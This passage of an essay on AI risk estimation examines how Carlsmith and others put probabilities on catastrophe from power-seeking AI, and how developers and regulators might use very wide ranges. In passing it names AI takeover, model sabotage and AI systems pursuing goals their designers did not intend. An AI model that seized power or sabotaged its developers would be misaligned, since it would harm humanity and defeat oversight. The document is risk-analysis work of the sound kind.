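Carlsmith's numbers multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5% and called "highly-unstable". He warned that people may fail to imagine updating on earlier premises, which is the mistake that turned 0.036 into 0.0001 above. He also suspected that the result depends on the number of premises, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. The number of steps also matters in the six-step example. Describing the same catastrophe in three steps, each with an independent log-uniform probability between 0.01 and 1, would give 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Carlsmith tried to reduce these biases by restating the argument with fewer premises, and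 he experimented with a simple model that sampled each premise's probability from a range between high and low values.

His 5% is a point estimate for one route to catastrophe. As he noted, it is a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For instance, a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

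In May 2022 he revised his estimate to "more than 10%", which has no stated upper limit. The revision at least doubled his original number within about a year, and nothing in the 5% indicated how far it might move. A Bayesian can correctly reply that a probability describes present opinion and that people should change their opinions, but a reader who had to plan around the 5% would still have wanted to know how easily it could change.

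The reviewers' overall probabilities ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The higher number is almost 4 million times the lower one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but he thought 5% was much too low as a point estimate.

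Some people's overall estimates didn't match the product of the probabilities they gave the six premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%, and he worried that arguments with many stages bias estimates downward. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but this person gave 15% overall. Routes to catastrophe outside the six premises could explain part of these gaps. People may also have no settled opinion for either method to measure, and the question's format may partly determine their answers.

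### What other published estimates claim

The superforecasters' final median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. They disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the later steps. They were more confident than he was that powerful AI would arrive and be hard to make safe, but much less confident that it would do enormous damage or take control.

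The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described a tournament of superforecasters and experts on various threats, held from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts.

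In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance that AI will take over at 10 to 20%. That year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things will go very badly.

| Who and when | Event | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% | Point |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Same | More than 10% | One-sided bound |
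| Twelve reviewers, 2021 to 2023 | Same | 0.00002% to more than 77% | Spread across people |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023 | Same | 1% | Median of points |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2.1% | Median of points |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | Same | 12% | Median of points |
| Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | 10 to 20% | One person's range |
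| Amodei, 2025 | Things go very badly | 25% | Point |

These numbers measure different things. Humanity could lose control permanently without mass deaths, and "very badly" could cover much milder outcomes than either. AI has also advanced so much since 2023 that the older forecasts, especially for Carlsmith's first premise, are now mostly of historical interest.

### Why a spread of opinions is not a bound

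The spread from 0.00002% to 77% shows that the twelve reviewers disagree, but it is not an honest bound on the risk. As Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, an interval probability expresses what one assessor believes given the knowledge available to them. No reviewer claimed that the probability could be anywhere in that range.

The two kinds of range also behave differently. A thirteenth reviewer could widen the spread or leave it unchanged but could never narrow it, however good their evidence. The spread also depends on whom the organisers ask. Carlsmith noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. A panel of such people might give similar estimates that are all wrong.

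An analyst can still adopt the reviewers' opinions as a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly compares a credal set to a committee, but a real committee's opinions don't automatically form a credal set. The analyst has to judge that every reviewer's opinion is reasonable enough to keep, and that no reasonable opinion is missing. Excluding Thorstad's number raises the lowest product from about 1 in 4.5 million to 0.4%, the lowest among the eight remaining reviewers with complete answers.

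The analyst must also keep each person's answers together. Multiplying the nine reviewers' lowest answers for each premise gives about 1 in 80 million, and multiplying their highest gives 54%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers gives a narrower range, from about 1 in 4.5 million to 44%. The extra width comes from combinations of answers that no reviewer believes, much as interval arithmetic gives x − x a false width.

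Averages show the same effect. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging the products gives 11%. The second number is about twice the first because reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others, so the dependence in the six-step example also occurs in these reviewers' answers.

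### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo

Researchers have begun to build more formal models of AI risk, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on the best methods. One of the most detailed proposals is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed the method on cyberattacks that use large language models and have tested it in depth only on those. They believe it also applies to biological weapons and loss of control.

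The researchers calculate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They break the probability of success into steps, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code on it. They first estimate each input without AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and have an expert review each scenario. Experts then estimate most of the inputs for about five levels of AI capability. The researchers define each level by the hardest task the model can reliably solve on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems.

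For each input, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two limits. The group discusses the answers, and each expert can then revise their own. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also use language models to simulate experts with different backgrounds.

The researchers fit a beta distribution to each probability and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's distributions, and calculates the risk. Thousands of runs give a distribution that mixes the experts' beliefs. Drawing all of a run's inputs from the same expert preserves the links between that person's answers, so the procedure would give the 11% for Carlsmith's nine reviewers, not the 5.6%.

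The best guess gives the model information that bare limits don't contain, and it matters a great deal. For quantities without natural limits, such as costs, the researchers use a related curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6.

In the six-step example, this rule gives each step a mean of 0.235 when the best guess for every step is 0.1. With independent draws, the probability of catastrophe is then 0.00017. If the best guess for every step is 0.3 instead, the probability is 0.0025, about 15 times as high.

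According to the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts asked for one number tend to give the value they find most likely rather than their average. In the six-step example, the most likely value of the log-uniform distribution is 0.01, while its mean is 0.215. Fitting a curve is therefore much better than multiplying the experts' best guesses, which would give one in a trillion in that example.

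Murray and colleagues credited imprecise probability with representing interval-valued beliefs cleanly and separating ignorance from variation, but rejected it because the calculations can be demanding. This objection is reasonable for models with dozens of inputs and branching paths, where the work can grow quickly, as Iskandar's cell counts show. It is weaker for a simple chain of steps, where finding the output bounds from the input limits takes two multiplications.

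### Where this method could understate the risk

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They usually draw the values for an expert's different steps independently, so the simulation allows for disagreement between experts but not for one expert being too optimistic about several steps at once. A copula could represent such correlated errors, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas for their flexibility, but the cyber models omit them for simplicity. Modellers can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, but only if they have identified it.

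The models also leave out the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack when attacks are easier, and they assign no probability to routes the modellers didn't include. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average outcomes, not the full range of possible outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

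These simplifications all tend to lower the estimate for a chain of required steps, although assuming independence can raise it when there are alternative routes to the same goal. The method needs a supplement for extreme events such as an AI catastrophe.

The researchers nevertheless think their approach can support confident conclusions, such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. The six-step example shows that such conclusions can depend heavily on how the analyst treats dependence between the inputs. With log-uniform inputs, an analyst could be 95% confident that the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.02% if the inputs are independent, but only that it is below 25% if they are fully dependent.

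The inputs for cyberattacks are better known than those in that example. The researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before asking one security expert to review the full set. The expert objected to all three. One person's success isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that specialists can reject some wrong numbers. They can compare estimates with past attacks. An expert on permanent human disempowerment has no such record and would find it harder to recognise a false estimate.

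### Probability bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) avoid exact probabilities in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that seeking a precise number for an unprecedented event creates false precision, and they cite probability bounds analysis as an established precedent for using ranges. With their spreadsheet tool, assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and surroundings, and consider how each could lead to serious harm.

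For each scenario, assessors choose a severity level and a likelihood level. The highest of the six severity levels, "globally catastrophic", starts at 500 million deaths. Most likelihood levels are bands that cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the lowest is for events that are practically impossible. To choose a band, assessors can split a scenario into conditional steps, such as whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone misuses it, and whether harm follows. They record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario.

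A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the six-step catastrophe would kill at least 500 million people, the levels are as follows.

| Assumption about the six steps | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, independent | Just under 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| Uniform, independent | 0.017 | 9 |
| Log-uniform, fully dependent | 0.036 | 9 |

The bands hide the difference between 0.017 and 0.036, which is reasonable given how little the analyst knows. But the assessor still has to choose a distribution and take a view on dependence to decide which band the final probability belongs in.

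Selecting a single band also discards uncertainty that would otherwise carry through the model. If six steps each fall in the highest band, from 1 in 10 to certainty, their product can be anywhere from 1 in a million to certainty. That range covers six bands, but the assessor selects only one. The framework allows several entries for a scenario that could unfold in different ways, and assessors must write down how sensitive their estimate is to its main assumptions. Still, the width of a band comes from the scale and not from the evidence, so a well-studied risk and a pure guess get bands of the same width.

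Wisakanto and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, since fairly broad bands spare assessors the exhausting work of estimating their own uncertainty at every step. The approach may be worthwhile for a team comparing hundreds of scenarios, but it leaves out the main information needed by someone who wants to know how little anyone knows about a particular catastrophe.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates. The team then uses the highest estimate that still seems well justified, to avoid underestimating the risk. The report card likewise shows the highest risk level among related scenarios. Using the highest value resembles Gamma-maximin, except that it builds caution into the risk estimate before any official has chosen a decision rule. A larger team can also produce a higher estimate just because it has more members, just as adding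 reviewers to a panel can only widen the spread.

### What a p-box would add

Murray and colleagues use precise distributions, and Wisakanto and colleagues use bands. A p-box would use a best guess without requiring a complete distribution. Suppose the analyst in the six-step example can also defend the claim that each probability is as likely to be below 0.1 as above it. This fixes the median of each distribution at 0.1 but doesn't otherwise constrain its shape.

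In the worst case, each input is 0.1 half the time and 1 the other half, with a mean of 0.55. In the best case, it is 0.01 half the time and 0.1 the other half, with a mean of 0.055. Raising these means to the sixth power gives the bounds for independent inputs.

| What the analyst can defend | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Limits only | 10⁻¹² to 1 |
| Limits and medians | 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 |
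| Limits, medians and independence | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.028 |

Without independence, all six numbers could be high together half the time, so the upper bound is about 0.5. Specifying the medians only halves the original upper bound, while adding independence cuts it by a further factor of 18. The last row is therefore reassuring mostly because it assumes that a mistake about one step is unrelated to mistakes about the others. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers suggest that this assumption is wrong for AI.

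## What AI developers and regulators can do with very wide ranges

For the six-step catastrophe, log-uniform inputs with unknown dependence gave a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 0.036. The upper end is 36,000 times the lower one, but even a range this wide can be enough for some of the decisions that developers and regulators face, though not for others.

### Is a safety measure worth its cost?

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The measure breaks even if the chance of catastrophe without it is 0.00002 ($1 billion divided by $50 trillion, half the damage), which lies inside the range.

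| Probability of catastrophe | Average saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (lower bound) | $50 million | −$950 million |
| 0.0001 (log-uniform, independent) | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.036 (upper bound) | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

An analyst who treats the inputs as independent would buy the measure, and so would an official who follows Gamma-maximin. Maximality permits either buying it or doing nothing, because doing nothing is better at the bottom of the range. The analyst and the official would disagree if the price rose above about $5 billion, the most the analyst would pay, because the official would pay up to $1.8 trillion. If the inputs were uniform instead of log-uniform, the upper bound would be 0.14 and the official would pay up to $7 trillion.

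Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Buying the measure could waste at most $950 million, while skipping it could cost almost 2,000 times as much, so the rule favours buying. The upper bound would have to fall about 900-fold, to below 0.00004, before the rule favoured doing nothing.

All of this assumes that the measure halves the risk. If it cut the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability would be 0.001, and the analyst who assumes independence would no longer adopt the measure. Some measures might even raise the risk, for example by pushing development towards less careful companies. Acting would then have a bad worst case too, so preparing for the worst would not necessarily mean acting.

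### Which measure is better?

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. One halves the probability of a step in the chain, and the other cuts the probability of a different step by a tenth. If p is the probability of catastrophe without either measure, the remaining risk is 0.5p with the first and 0.9p with the second. The first lowers the risk by 0.4p more, which is positive for every p in the range, so the developer can choose correctly without knowing p even to within a factor of 10,000.

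An analyst who calculated a separate range for each measure and then compared them would miss this. The remaining risk is 0.0000005 to 0.018 with the halving and 0.0000009 to 0.032 with the smaller cut. Subtracting the first range from the second gives −0.018 to 0.032, which wrongly suggests that either measure might be better. As with x − x, this treats one unknown number as two. The correct range for the difference is 0.0000004 to 0.014.

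The developer doesn't need to know the two effects exactly, since a measure that cuts one step by 30 to 60% is better than one that cuts another by 5 to 20%. The assumption that the measures cost the same matters more. If the halving costs $1 billion more, it is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.000025, and the range no longer determines which measure is better.

The chain also has to be right. Suppose another route to catastrophe bypasses the step that the developer would halve but not the step that it would cut by a tenth. If this route is more than four times as likely as the original one, the smaller cut prevents more catastrophes.

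In a 2026 report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk, Jackson and colleagues made a similar point about comparing models. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank three safety measures in the same order. That agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either figure.

Agreement between models is less reassuring if they share a mistake, and many of them probably do. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. With five inputs, the modeller would need to describe the relationships between 10 pairs, and with ten inputs, 45 pairs. Describing them all can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats the purpose. Bounds that allow any dependence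 avoid this work but are wider, and the ranking of the two measures stays the same despite the extra width.

The paper also suggests averaging several models and giving more weight to those that predict better, as weather forecasters do. But weather forecasters can check their models every day, while there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the weights.

### Has a model crossed a limit?

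Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model whose probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000.

| Range for the probability | What it proves |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.036 | The model breaks the limit |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.00005 | The model respects the limit |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.036 | Neither |

An exact probability always shows whether a model passes or fails. With independent log-uniform inputs, the six-step estimate is just under 1 in 10,000, so the model passes. With full dependence, the estimate is 360 times the limit, so a developer who was free to choose the assumption could decide whether the model passes.

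Experts at the workshop worried that risk models cover only some of the ways AI could do harm, so that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. The results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the covered scenarios aren't too high. A lower bound can prove that an AI model breaks the limit and can help people compare safety measures, but it can't prove that the model is safe enough.

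A range that straddles the limit shows neither a breach nor compliance, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach, the developer benefits from ignorance, because the lower bound stays low as long as nobody studies the risk. If the developer must prove compliance, it has a reason to pay for that research, and it also has the best access to the model. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. Participants also warned against letting one organisation both sell services to a developer and audit it.

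A developer doesn't have to understand the whole chain to prove that a model complies with a limit. If it can show that two of the six steps each have a probability of at most 0.01, given the earlier steps, then the product is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the other four probabilities are and however the six vary together. With ranges this wide, compliance with some limits may still be impossible to prove, so putting the burden on developers could ban harmless models along with dangerous ones.

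Developers can test some steps in the chain by experiment. They already run uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a dangerous task, such as hacking, when they have access to the AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check parts of a risk model. However, showing that a step has a probability below 0.01 would take a large trial, and the developer would still have to deal with routes to harm outside the chain.

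### Numbers, ranges or words

European rules put much of this burden on developers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign the chapter promise to go ahead with such a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

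Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can choose the form. The Code's examples include a word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros. A probability distribution is also acceptable. These requirements don't limit how wide a range may be, so a developer could report "0.0001 to 3.6%" in a permitted format.

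The decision doesn't have to rest on that estimate. Companies must sort risks into tiers defined by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definitions. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, which has to account for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get around. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion, describes the margin and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail.

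A safety margin partly serves as an upper bound, since it makes the company stop before it reaches the limit. But the company sets both the limit and the margin, and it can express both in words instead of numbers. If the company calls a risk "unlikely", an outsider can't check whether the margin is large enough without knowing whether "unlikely" includes a probability of 1 in 100.

The Code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they can answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into a single industry view. Averaging the dates would hide the disagreement between companies, which a regulator might most want to see.

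California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It expresses likelihood only in words, requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Jackson and colleagues observe that both the European and the Californian rules leave the methods of assessment largely undefined. The Code, for example, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

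Companies also mostly describe risk in words. Jackson and colleagues find that companies' limits are largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to describe how much help a model might give someone who wants to build a biological weapon. *Safety security framework*, a template for developers, likewise defines an unacceptable risk of cyberattack by what a model could do on its own. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible.

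It makes sense to define limits by capability because testers can check whether a model completes a task but can't check a probability of catastrophe. But a capability is not a risk, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and someone still has to judge how much danger it creates. If a company calls that danger "very low", nobody can tell whether it is above or below 0.00002, the break-even probability for the $1 billion measure, whereas a numerical range that spans 0.00002 at least shows that the question is open.

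### Should governments ignore these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would prefer governments not to use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability to the people it restricts.

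They see three ways to do that and think all of them fail for AI. An insurer can point to the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third way is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave numbers close to zero.

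They also argue that we can't decide whom to trust by looking at who has a good record on other questions. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about a trillion forecasts to identify the better one by Brier score with 95% confidence.

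That number is so large mainly because the forecasters face different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So a track record can show that someone exaggerates small risks. But nobody has 800 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about similar events.

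They list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, including that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They mention possible reasons for underestimating it but set them aside, because they believe the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

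In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies that their starting principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. He points out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a new technology poses a serious risk of catastrophe, he recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

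Tokson also thinks that AI risk has useful precedents if one splits it into parts. AI already exceeds people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. These examples give a forecaster some evidence, but not nearly enough to determine a probability. Tokson says one then needs only to multiply the estimates for the parts. For the six-step catastrophe, multiplying averages gave 0.0001 when the correct answer could be as high as 0.036, so this advice could make the risk look much too small.

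The dispute is partly about which end of the range should guide policy. A measure that helps "even if the risk is negligible" must be worth its cost at the lower bound. The $1 billion measure fails this test unless it has other benefits worth at least $950 million. Under Tokson's rule, which uses the upper bound, the measure passes easily. The range can't settle which test to use, because that depends on how cautious policy should be and who should have to prove what.

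Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't present a guess as a measurement. But their conclusion also depends on a forecast, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This forecast is supported by no more past cases than the claims they criticise. A policy that suits a range of estimates should also work well if the risk is high, but their test checks only whether it works well if the risk is low.

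The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives no probabilities and recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects, among other things, to treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them a lower priority.

A third approach is to keep asking experts, but to ask them more questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls belief, and at most 4/6, which he calls plausibility. Someone who extrapolates from the visible sides would say 1/3.

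An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have complete evidence, with a quarter of it for catastrophe and three-quarters against. The same 25% could also come from evidence that is 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. In that second case, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, and more research could change the estimate completely. A policymaker could use the two extra questions to find out which case applies.

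Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both leave the rest of their belief unassigned because they don't know, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, the result is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn's questions for experts are therefore more useful than the arithmetic for combining their answers.

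### How people react to wide ranges

Even a sound range may fail to persuade people. In a 1995 paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster had participants compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, one of 140 to 150 and the other of 50 to 300. They told participants that the right answer was 159. Although only the wider range contained it, 90% preferred the narrow one.

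Preferring the narrow range makes some sense, because it missed by only nine countries and would have told someone who just wanted a rough idea more. But it would mislead anyone who needed to know whether the UN had more than 150 members, and a regulator enforcing a limit needs to answer that kind of question.

People who give estimates seem to anticipate this preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group had to give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. The typical member of this group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time, and students who heard about such wide ranges in class often called them worthless. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people sacrifice accuracy to be informative, as they would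 in conversation. Readers should take the width of a person's range as a hint about the likely size of the error, and should not treat its ends as limits on the answer.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they could answer as broadly as they liked. Letting them say "don't know" allowed them to avoid this. Surveys of AI experts could offer the same option for each step of a risk model. An expert who knows nothing about one step would leave its probability between 0 and 1, and the bounds on the other steps would still constrain the product.

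Choosing the expert with the most precise answer is also risky. In the five experiments of *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*, people who gave narrower ranges were right less often. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that a wide forecast may look better once the outcome is known, because it can accommodate many outcomes. Someone who forecasts AI catastrophes can't count on this, since the decision comes long before any outcome.

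In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a fact, such as an unemployment figure, reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. But their ranges were far narrower than 10⁻⁶ to 0.036, so the result may not apply to AI risk.

The economist Charles Manski, who favours minimax regret for choices like the $1 billion measure, has long argued that governments should be given ranges even if they don't want them. He retells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson is supposed to have told an economist that ranges are for cattle and demanded a number. Manski calls the usual practice of giving a single number "incredible certitude". In 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years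 and gave no range, although the effects of such a complicated law were very hard to foresee. Manski argues that stronger assumptions produce sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe.

Johnson's impatience had some basis. If everyone in a budget debate uses the same official number, nobody can pick a more convenient one. With a range from 10⁻⁶ to 0.036, a lobbyist for AI companies could quote the lower end and a campaigner for a ban could quote the upper end, and both would be quoting the analysts accurately.
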